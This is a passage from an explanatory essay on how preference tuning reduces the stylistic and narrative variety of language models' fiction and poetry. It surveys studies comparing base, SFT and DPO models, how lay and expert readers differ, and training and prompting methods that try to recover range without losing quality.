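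Their second reply is that professional editing produces *The New Yorker*, and Olmo moved farthest from that magazine's stories. In the final version, the combined share was 20 points below the authors' on *New Yorker* stories, but only about 7 points below on workshop stories and 6 on StoryStar ones. This reply is partly persuasive. The magazine's editors also choose the stories, so its style depends heavily on which writers they accept. The workshop stories went through feedback, revision and approval, yet their style resembles that of the unedited StoryStar ones.

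The lost variety matters when a user asks for a particular voice, because a model that responds in its usual voice has not helped in the ordinary sense of the word. Li and colleagues told the tuned models to keep the tone, style and voice of the story they were continuing. The original authors' endings differed in style by up to 0.61 between sources, on a measure that is close to zero when two collections match. The endings from the final version of the model differed by at most 0.01, so it wrote in nearly the same style whether it was finishing a *New Yorker* story or one from a free website.

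Li and colleagues did not test the endings on readers and make no claim about which were better. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) offers some evidence about quality. Sui gave 28 models the opening of a story and used each model's probabilities to compare how surprising the author's next sentence and the model's own were. The authors' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising, and tuning widened the gap. Part of that gap exists by construction, because text drawn from a model's own probabilities is on average less surprising under those probabilities than text from another source. Sui therefore relies mainly on a measure that subtracts how likely each sentence is without the story before it, and the gap remains. Less predictable writing also tended to have higher quality scores, though the benefit shrank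 at the extremes. This fits a "sweet spot" somewhere between the cautious writing of assistants and the sprawling writing of base models.

### Stories that explain themselves

A story's style and emotion reveal little about its plot. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied the decisions behind a story, such as whether it has subplots and who resolves the crisis. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a language model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi models. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, much longer than those in most studies of this kind.

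To decide what to measure, they had another language model compare the six versions of a story and propose questions that would tell them apart. Removing duplicates left 304 questions with fixed answers. A third model answered all of them for each of the 61,608 stories, and its answers agreed well with people's on a sample of 240. A classifier given only the answers about narrative, not style, scored 93 out of 100 at separating human stories from AI ones.

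| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The resolution is understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The text names emotions outright | 8% | 29% |

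The AI stories also left fewer loose ends and jumped about less in time. The first invented ladder scene, where Tom realises that some things "had never been about the ladder", is close to the typical AI story in this table. But half of the published authors also explained their themes, so explaining a theme is not a fault in itself. A reader would notice the problem only after seeing the same kind of ending many times.

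Writing teachers tell students to show feelings instead of naming them. In the last two rows, the models follow this rule far more strictly than published authors do, but oddly break it by stating the theme. A writer who followed a checklist without knowing when to ignore it might produce something similar. The articulability view would predict this, although the table isn't enough to show that a checklist was responsible.

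Russell and colleagues also report that human stories are rarer, meaning that they are farther from their nearest neighbours when each story's answers are used as coordinates. The human story was the rarest of the six for 58% of prompts, compared with 17% expected by chance. This comparison is tilted towards finding human stories rarer, because five sixths of the collection is AI writing and every AI story has four other AI stories from the same prompt. A fairer measure is each story's distance from the average for its own source, which was 22% greater for human stories than for a typical model's. Even this measure compares thousands of published stories by many authors with the output of one model at a time.

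The way the prompts were written may exaggerate some differences. A short premise keeps a story's main plot and tends to drop its subplots, so a model working from the premise is less likely to include any. More importantly, StoryScope compares finished assistants with human writers and includes no base models, so it cannot by itself show that preference tuning caused any of these habits. The habit of explaining a story's themes, for example, might come from web text or from the example answers used in SFT. Someone could test this by generating stories with the saved versions of Olmo from each training stage and applying the same questions to them.

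### Original poems and pleasant ones

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared base and tuned models and asked people about the results. They used Llama 3.1 and several tuned versions of it, including Tulu, whose developers published a copy after each training stage. They chose tasks that reward unpredictability. One was a game of hide and seek, in which the model picks a hiding place and an opponent who can see its probabilities searches the most likely one. The score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so hiding at random would score about 71. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51, the SFT version 6 and the DPO version −30. SFT therefore lowered the score by 45 points, and DPO lowered it by another 36.

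Unpredictability helps a player win at hide and seek by definition, but readers have to judge whether it makes a better poem, so West and Potts asked people to compare poems. The base model and two fully tuned versions each wrote 20 four-line poems, five each about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Paid online raters made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems. Some raters chose the more original poem, others the more pleasant one, and others the one they preferred.

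| Winner of each contest | Most original | Most pleasant | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Llama's own tuned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Raters' preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08). Developers who train a model on such preferences will get pleasant poems but have no reason to expect original ones. West and Potts suggest this is why tuned models write as they do.

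However, a rater could call a poem the most original of fifteen and still think it terrible. The base model's winning coffee poem opens with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and ends by telling the brain to wake up. Ranked by preference, the base model's poems had a median of 10.5 out of 15, the worst of the three models.

Yet one of them won a contest. With only four contests this may be luck, but a more variable writer should also produce many weak poems and an occasional favourite. The tuned model is the better choice for someone who will read only one poem, but it may not be for someone willing to read twenty and keep the best.

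### Which readers prefer which text

The poem raters were ordinary members of the public. Several recent studies have found that such readers disagree with people trained in literature. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three chatbots write short excerpts in the style of 50 celebrated authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers were not shown their own excerpts.

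With ordinary prompting, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts and the general readers mildly preferred the AI ones. The study reports odds ratios for writing quality of 0.13 for the trained writers and 1.82 for the general readers, and describes the trained writers' preference as up to eightfold. That overstates the preference, because the ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI text by the odds that the reader picks the human text, which squares the ordinary odds. The square root of each ratio is more intuitive.

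| Readers | Odds ratio | Share choosing the AI text | Agreement among readers (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| 516 general readers | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |

The last column runs from zero, for agreement no better than chance, to one. General readers barely agreed with one another, so their 57% hardly amounts to a shared taste, but preference tuning treats it as one. If these readers supplied the training data, and a model initially wrote both kinds of prose equally often, the ideally tuned model at β = 0.1 would write the slightly more popular kind about 95% of the time. The trained writers' opposite view would make little difference unless they were a large share of the raters.

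*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons that the 28 writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly praised flow and clarity, often saying that one excerpt was "easier to follow". The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. OpenAI had similarly asked InstructGPT's raters to reward clear language. Judging by these choices, a model tuned for helpfulness seems to have learned to please readers like the lay judges.

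The experts' verdict has its own bias, because they were judging work by people with much the same training and may have recognised and rewarded a shared idea of good prose. But they disliked the chatbots' default voice rather than all machine writing, since their preference reversed once a model had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works. The chatbots in the study also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

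Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found a more general version of this split in *The Reader is the Metric*. They pooled five earlier datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers, measured 17 features of each text, from sentence length to changes of mood, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's choices. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay, gave weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the second, mostly expert, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and shifts of feeling. The steadier emotion that Li and colleagues measured would matter more to the second group.

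This comparison of lay and expert readers is limited because only 13 of the 101 readers were critics or professional writers, and the two groups judged different texts. Sixty-eight of the lay readers were business students rating film synopses, while one panel of experts compared *New Yorker* stories with AI stories. The texts may therefore explain some of the difference between the groups. Still, the difference is consistent with Chakrabarty and colleagues' result, where both groups read the same kinds of excerpt.

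These studies compare tuned models with human writers, so none shows that general readers or experts would have preferred a base model. They do show that preferences vary between groups of readers, so "readers prefer it" doesn't settle whether the lost variety mattered. This difference between readers is harder to reconcile with Spangher and colleagues' finding that experts' best-of lists contained nothing that written criteria missed. One possible explanation is that experts' standards are easy to write down but are rarely included in the instructions for raters.

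### Judging whole sets of stories

All of these readers judged texts one or two at a time, so the studies could not detect a lack of range. A story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias is fine on its own, and only someone who has read several of them will be tired of the repetition.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) comes closest to testing sets of stories, though it measures how much individual stories resemble one another. People read three stories written for the same prompt and chose which of two was closer in narrative to the third. When the third story came from a model, they chose a different model's story over a human's 91% of the time. When the third story was human, they still chose the model's story over another human's 73% of the time, though this figure comes from only 11 groups of three. The models seem to write a kind of average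 story, which resembles each human story more than the human stories resemble one another.

D K and Hatzel extended the comparison to ten models, using an automatic method that agreed with people 82% of the time. The Olmo version that had been through SFT but not DPO wrote the stories least similar to one another. This again suggests that preference tuning narrows fiction beyond what SFT does. They left out the base model because it couldn't write coherent stories of the required length. They compared the stories only for similarity and didn't measure which ones people liked.

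A made-up example shows why tests of how much readers like a model's stories have to use sets of stories. Suppose readers fall into four equal groups, each with a different favourite kind of story. A tuned model always writes a kind that everybody rates 7 out of 10. A more varied model writes all four favourites equally often, and each reader rates their own favourite kind 9 and the others 5. In comparisons of single stories, the tuned model wins 75% of the time. But a reader who looks through eight stories from the varied model has a 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, chance of finding at least one they rate 9. Training on ratings that compare one answer with another would remove this variety, although most readers would find a better story by browsing the varied model's work.

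A fairly cheap experiment could test whether real readers behave like this. The base, SFT and DPO versions of one model would each write eight short stories for each of a few dozen prompts. The base model would need example stories in its prompt to stay coherent. Researchers would screen out broken or unfinished stories by the same standard for every version, so that the tuned models couldn't win on competence alone. Stories by eight human writers per prompt would serve as a comparison.

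One group would be ordinary readers of fiction, and the other would be editors or critics who had written none of the stories. Some readers in each group would choose between single stories, while others would read whole sets, pick their favourite story, and say which set they would want to continue.

If both groups preferred the DPO version, in single stories and in sets, the sceptics would be right about fiction as well as programs. If it won with single stories but lost with sets, the variety would have been worth keeping, and the usual way of collecting preferences would not measure its value. The groups might also disagree, with lay readers content to keep reading the tuned model's stories and editors soon tiring of them. Developers would then have to decide which group's preferences to follow.

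## Whether helpfulness and range can be had together

Developers would not have to choose between editors and lay readers if a model could write as well as current assistants and still surprise people who read many of its stories. Such a model is impossible if the loss of range comes from helpfulness itself, but it may be possible if the loss comes from current training methods. Some of the loss is unavoidable, though simple arithmetic suggests this part is small.

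### What a trade-off curve shows

In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred story ending A to ending B. A model that always writes A does best in single comparisons. If another model writes A with probability q and B otherwise, it beats the always-A model with probability 0.5q + 0.4(1 − q), because each model wins half the time when both write A, and B beats A 40% of the time.

| Share of A | Effective number of endings | Wins against a model that always writes A |
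|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 98% | 1.04 | 49.8% |
| 80% | 1.5 | 48% |
| 60% | 1.9 | 46% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 45% |

Plotting wins against variety turns these rows into a trade-off curve. No training method can beat this curve, because it follows directly from what raters like. But a model can move along it to gain a lot of variety while losing few wins. A model that goes from writing ending A 98% of the time to an even split nearly doubles its effective number of endings, and its win rate falls by less than five percentage points.

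Real models do worse than this. Suppose a developer raises a tuned model's sampling temperature until it writes A 54% of the time, B 36% and gibberish 10%. Its readable stories split 60/40, as in the fourth row, but it wins only 41% of comparisons if raters always reject gibberish. Lowering the temperature again would improve quality but reduce variety, moving the model along its existing curve. Progress means moving the curve itself, for example with a method that removes the gibberish but keeps the 60/40 split.

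*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that adds a small reward when the model picks a token other than its most likely one and a second network fails to predict the result. The reward shrinks as that choice becomes familiar. The table shows the results for Gemma-2B, a small open model, when it summarised Reddit posts.

| Training | Reward-model score | Variety of wording | Similarity of meaning |
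|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −0.52 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| RLHF with curiosity | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

The new method regained about 37% of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed, but only about 18% of the variety in meaning. The reward model's score didn't fall, so the method improved on ordinary RLHF. With the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, however, it regained only about 8% of the variety in wording and about 6% of the variety in meaning. The score is also a weak check on quality, because the models were trained to raise it.

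### Separate weights for spread and closeness

Slocum and colleagues compared whole curves. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the KL penalty's two effects separate weights: γ for spread, measured by the entropy H(π), and β for straying from the reference model, measured by the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref). The quantity to maximise is

expected reward + γ × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

If γ equals β, this is the ordinary objective. The ideal solution is now

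π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/γ) × exp(r(y)/γ)

A larger γ reduces the influence of both reward differences and the starting model. Here is the 60/40 example again, with β fixed at 0.1.

| γ | Share of A, equal start | Share of A if the model began with 10% A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 98% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 72% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |

Raising the ordinary β to 1 would also give 60% in the middle column, but it would leave A at 14% in the last one, a problem that separate weights solve and a stronger penalty can't.

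Slocum and colleagues tested the method by tuning Mistral-7B, another small open model, on one set of preference data with DPO and with their own objective, Soft Preference Learning. They plotted quality against variety, varying the sampling temperature for DPO and γ for Soft Preference Learning. Soft Preference Learning had the better curve in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures. DPO did better with sampling rules that cut off the least likely tokens, but Soft Preference Learning still beat all of these in six of the nine pairings.

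In the stories about a doctor and a relative, one DPO story about Dr. Amelia broke down into fragments of computer code at a temperature of 1.4. With γ at twice β, the sample stories stayed readable and had doctors named Alanna and Emma Hughes. On the hardest school mathematics problems, 84 attempts with the new method did as well as 128 with DPO. Ordinary DPO remained best on easy and medium problems, where giving the most likely answer works well.

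Slocum and colleagues explain the advantage by noting that γ flattens the probabilities of whole texts, so the best text stays the most likely, while a higher sampling temperature flattens each token's probabilities separately. This can't be the whole explanation. If a model gives one good text a probability of 99%, and a million nonsense texts share the other 1% equally, doubling the temperature for whole texts means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. The good text is still the most likely, but the nonsense texts together now have about 99% of the probability. But the trained models never wrote mostly nonsense, even with γ at eleven times β, probably because they learned from pairs of readable answers, so training never pushed them towards gibberish.

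Quality eventually fell as γ rose, and the best results came from settings well below γ = 1. Slocum and colleagues suspect that rater error is part of the reason.

### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the ordinary penalty and change the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and answers below it keep their scores. Among the answers above it, the one that the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives

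new reward(y) = r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Answers that are rarer under the starting model get a larger bonus, which is the reverse of a typicality bias. When this reward goes into the formula for the ideal solution, the bonus cancels π_ref(y) exactly, so all good answers become equally likely. The table gives an example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.8.

| Ending | Share at the start | Reward | Share after ordinary tuning | New reward | Share with new rewards |
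|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 60% | 1.0 | 64% | 1.00 | 33% |
| Parting | 30% | 1.0 | 32% | 1.07 | 33% |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 0.9 | 4% | 1.18 | 33% |

The change takes two lines of code and needs no separate measure of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues report that it improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a correction, called inverse probability scaling, based on how probable an outcome is.

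The example shows one drawback of the method. The ambiguous ending was slightly less popular, and the new rewards erase that difference, so the results depend heavily on where the developer sets the threshold. The method also makes individual texts equally likely, and there are vastly more ways to write a long story than a short one. A model that reached this target would almost never write a short story, even if short ones were just as good. Training on small batches of the model's own outputs would probably stop well before that point.

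### Learning from rare answers that people like

DPO needs pairs of answers, and developers often make them by drawing many answers from a model and pairing the highest-scoring one with the lowest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's formula but changes how the pairs are chosen. The preferred answer is the one least like the others among those scoring near the top, and the rejected answer is the most ordinary of those scoring near the bottom.

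Suppose a model writes five stories about estranged brothers. Two reconciliations score 10 and 9, a parting scores 8.5, a weak reconciliation scores 1.5 and a garbled ghost story scores 0.5. The usual rule teaches the model to prefer the best reconciliation to the ghost story. If "near" means within a fifth of the range, the new rule teaches it to prefer the parting to the weak reconciliation. The model still learns to avoid bad writing, without learning that a good story must end in reconciliation.

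Lanchantin and colleagues first tried this on requests for a random person's first name, birthplace and job. Llama's 8-billion-parameter chat model gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The new rule increased variety by up to 30% over that model and by up to 45.6% over ordinary DPO, and a separate reward model scored its answers higher than DPO's. For stories, the reported increase in variety was 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

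The names are an easy case because no name is better than another. Every answer in the right format got the same reward, so the method only trained the model to prefer rare names to common ones. One of the story tasks asked only for five keywords that might appear in a story with a given title, which is far from writing literature.

A rule that always favours rare answers could make one of them the new default. Lanchantin and colleagues' online version guards against this by drawing fresh answers from the model during training, so a name that becomes common loses its advantage. It produced up to 9% more variety than the version trained on a fixed set of pairs.

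Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used stories by people instead of a model's own answers. Their data came from r/WritingPrompts, with readers' votes deciding which of two stories was better. They measured each story's deviation, its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt, and used it as a weight:

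loss for a pair = deviation of the preferred story × ordinary DPO loss

Four popular stories about a dog on the moon might include three adventures and a fourth story about loneliness. If the adventures are 0.2 apart from one another and 0.8 from the fourth story, each adventure has a deviation, or average distance from the other stories, of (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.4, and the fourth has 0.8. If each story appears in the same number of pairs, weighting the pairs by deviation raises the fourth story's share of the training signal from 25% to 40%.

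The stories from their best model, a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, were about as varied as the human ones in the dataset and close in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A comparison by human readers supported the result. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in variety and a 5% fall in quality, by a score based on Reddit votes. In its example, the prompt has someone ask a trembling new king why he is shaking. GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while the new model's stories included a dark fantasy about bear princes and a supernatural tale set underwater.

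Even with the weighting, a small β still exaggerates preferences. Suppose the common ending A beats the rare ending B 60% of the time, and their deviations are 0.4 and 0.8. Training gives A's wins a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and B's wins 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, as if 57% of raters preferred B. At β = 0.1, the ideal model would then write B 95% of the time, so the weighting would only replace overuse of A with overuse of B. Chung and colleagues' models kept their variety, which suggests that training on many different stories stops far from this ideal. Quality dropped when there were few stories per prompt, but a small change to the formula or better example stories fixed the problem.

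*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that scores whole sets of answers to train for both quality and variety of meaning. It uses determinantal point processes, which measure a set's variety by the determinant of its similarity matrix. For two texts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so a pair with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19 and a pair with 0.5 scores 0.75. Adding a near-copy of an existing answer brings the set's variety score close to zero.

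### Protecting the choice of subject

All these methods change preference tuning or the reinforcement learning that follows it, although much of the narrowing in Olmo 3 happened earlier, during SFT. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) address that earlier stage in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They separate what a text is about from how the model writes it, and let SFT change only how the model writes.

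One method puts short tags before each pretraining passage, naming its topic, characters, location and so on. The model learns to predict the tags as well as the text, so it learns how varied the subjects of ordinary writing are. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also have tags, but the model receives almost no training on predicting them. It learns how to answer well on a given subject, while the range of subjects it chooses stays mostly as it was after pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model first generates tags at random, such as "LOCATION:Baghdad", and then writes a story to fit them.

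Springer and colleagues trained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters in this way and asked them for stories beginning "Once upon a time". They had another language model label each story's location, genre, main character and five other features, then averaged the entropy of the labels.

| 2.5-billion-parameter model | Entropy of story features | Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests |
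|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.56 | – |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.88 | 62.4% |
| After SFT with tags | 8.30 | 62.3% |

Ordinary SFT reduced entropy by 1.68 points and the new method reduced it by 0.26, so the tags prevented about 85% of the loss without lowering accuracy. The new method's stories were also more varied than those from ordinary SFT at each level of quality, as judged by a language model. The two models had the same amount of pretraining and the same SFT examples, so this is some of the best evidence that much of the trade-off between helpfulness and range comes from present methods.

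The remedy takes a lot of compute, however, because it has to begin in pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary SFT. They also did not apply preference tuning, which would need similar protection because a reward for the whole answer would otherwise favour whichever tags led to high scores.

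The tags also preserve range only in the features they label. They could make a model write about Baghdad as often as the city appears in its pretraining data, but no tag records whether a narrator explains the moral or how a line of dialogue reveals a death.

In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) let a model insert a marker into its own text to switch to freer writing, closer to a base model's. Annotators rated this model's stories more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases, and quality did not fall. The model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning on mathematics, where it gained about five percentage points more on one benchmark. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also uses explicit markers, each for a different mode of answering.

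### Asking for several answers at once

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality-bias explanation, recommend verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example prompt "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user or a program then picks one joke at random according to those probabilities. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one must produce four others. Zhang and colleagues report that this increases variety without any training.

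The prompt changes two things at once by asking for several answers and for their probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested whether asking for the probabilities helps. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of all distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. If a model gives 50 answers, of which 40 are distinct and each earns half marks, its coverage is 40%. The table shows the coverage of 200 answers to open-ended prompts.

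| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all possible answers | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| Verbalized sampling's original prompt | 25.5% | 17.5% |

On these prompts, asking for probabilities didn't help. On simple questions with a fixed set of right answers, such as naming a country in North America, it slightly helped Llama and usually slightly hurt GPT-4o. Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling therefore seems to come from asking for many answers in one reply. However, coverage measures how well a prompt serves someone who wants the whole list, so it doesn't show which prompt is better for giving a thousand users one varied answer each.

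Asking for a long list can make answers worse and shorter. When Liu and colleagues chose a model at random and asked for one answer at a time, 50 answers contained about 14 distinct ones, with an average quality of 4.9. Asking for all 50 at once doubled the number of distinct answers to about 28, but quality fell to 3.7, and answers later in a list tended to be worse. On another set of prompts, the listed answers were about a third as long. The shorter length matters little for names or jokes, but it makes the method unsuitable for full-length stories unless the model lists plots first and writes each story separately.

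Springer and colleagues tried both approaches on models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Asking for ideas first, or for several stories in one reply, made the tuned models' stories more varied, but still much less varied than the base models'. Larger tuned models usually wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, although larger base models wrote more varied stories. Better prompts can recover some of the range that tuning hides, but it seems they cannot recover all of it.

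Liu and colleagues' remedy is a router, a small program that predicts which of 18 models will give the best set of answers to each prompt. It raised coverage from 23.8% for the best single model to 26.3%. Choosing the best model for each prompt with hindsight would have given 33.0%, so the best model varies from prompt to prompt. However, the router doesn't widen any one model's range, and producing a set of answers took two to three times as long.

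### Habits that the measures miss

Most of these results depend on word counts, embeddings or labels for a few features. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that such measures are too superficial. It looks at two other features of stories, the emotional arc (how feelings rise and fall) and the type of opening. Models trained with methods designed to preserve variety still lost much of it in both features.

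The most serious challenge to the remedies is that a model could score high on measured variety while repeating one pattern. A model rewarded for keeping its stories far apart in embedding space could set one in Baghdad, one underwater and one on the moon, but begin each with the weather, pass through a setback and end in quiet hope. An editor would recognise the pattern by the third story. Other evidence makes this plausible. Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity hardly matched readers' judgments of form, and the tuned models that Li and colleagues studied wrote fewer quarrels whatever story they were continuing.

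The workshop paper's preliminary diagnosis is that preference data weakly and implicitly favour certain story arcs and openings, and that training amplifies this preference. The formula for the ideal solution predicts this amplification, and a bonus for unusual vocabulary or settings does not counteract it.

A method that rewards variety on a chosen measure protects only the variety that measure detects. Soft Preference Learning doesn't rely on such a measure. It softens every reward difference, including ones nobody has noticed, so a large enough γ should also weaken a habit of hopeful endings. However, a model can also gain entropy by varying its wording, and nobody can tell from entropy alone which kind of variety it has gained. Comparing story arcs and openings across models trained with different values of γ would be a useful test.

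### Training on better writing

A different approach is to improve what models learn to write first and address variety afterwards. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, the trained writers who judged excerpts came to prefer machine text once a model had trained on an author's complete works. A model can evidently learn from good books much of what such readers value, without a rubric or preference pairs.

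That result is about quality. Each fine-tuned model imitates one author, so a reader would expect sixteen of its stories to share a voice. Fifty such models would have a wide range between them, as fifty writers do, but a developer who wants one general assistant would have to combine them. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) takes a step in that direction by first continuing a base model's pretraining on a varied collection of creative writing, so that later reinforcement learning has more styles to draw on.

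Some researchers at AI companies are now training models for literary quality. For *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, spent less than $500 training Qwen3.5-9B to write long stories. The model wrote five stories for each prompt, and the team added a sixth by a human author from a published anthology. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored all six with a rubric, and training made the model's writing more like the higher-scoring stories. The human story usually scored highest, so it helped the model keep improving even when the model's own stories had begun to score about the same as one another.

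The rubric rewards voice, character and theme, and subtracts points for predictable plots, generic language and explaining too much. The penalized faults are close to those that Russell and colleagues found in AI stories. The team added a penalty for overwrought language after seeing that models trained on the positive criteria satisfied them with purple prose, which the team hadn't foreseen.

In a blind comparison, human readers preferred the trained model's stories to those of the model it started from, often for their atmosphere and voice. The trained model ranked just below human authors among 15 sources of stories, but the judge was the same Gemini model that had supplied its rewards. The rubric grades one story at a time, so it can't detect a twist that the model repeats from story to story.

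### What would show that the trade-off had gone

To show convincingly that a new method achieves both helpfulness and range, researchers would plot quality against variety for that method and for ordinary DPO or RLHF. They would tune the same base model each way and vary the settings, including the sampling temperature and β. The new method would have to match the best quality that ordinary tuning reaches while keeping about as much variety as the base model shows among its good answers. A gain in variety at lower quality would not be enough, because raising the temperature can already provide that.

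People, not the reward model used in training, should judge quality by reading both single stories and whole sets, as in the experiment proposed earlier for fiction. Variety should also be measured on features that the training method never used, which a second team could choose after training. Emotional arcs, openings, points of view and explained morals would be good candidates. If variety rose only on the measures used in training, the method would have moved the repetition to other features of the stories.

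The model must also stay useful for everything else. It should follow instructions as well as before and write a conventional story for someone who wants one. When a request leaves room for variety, its writing should vary without a special prompt.

Such a model might still lose slightly in single comparisons, as in the 60/40 example, and a loss of that size would be due to variety itself. If models using the best methods kept losing by much more after researchers had removed incoherent stories and readers had judged whole sets, that would be evidence that the trade-off is inherent.
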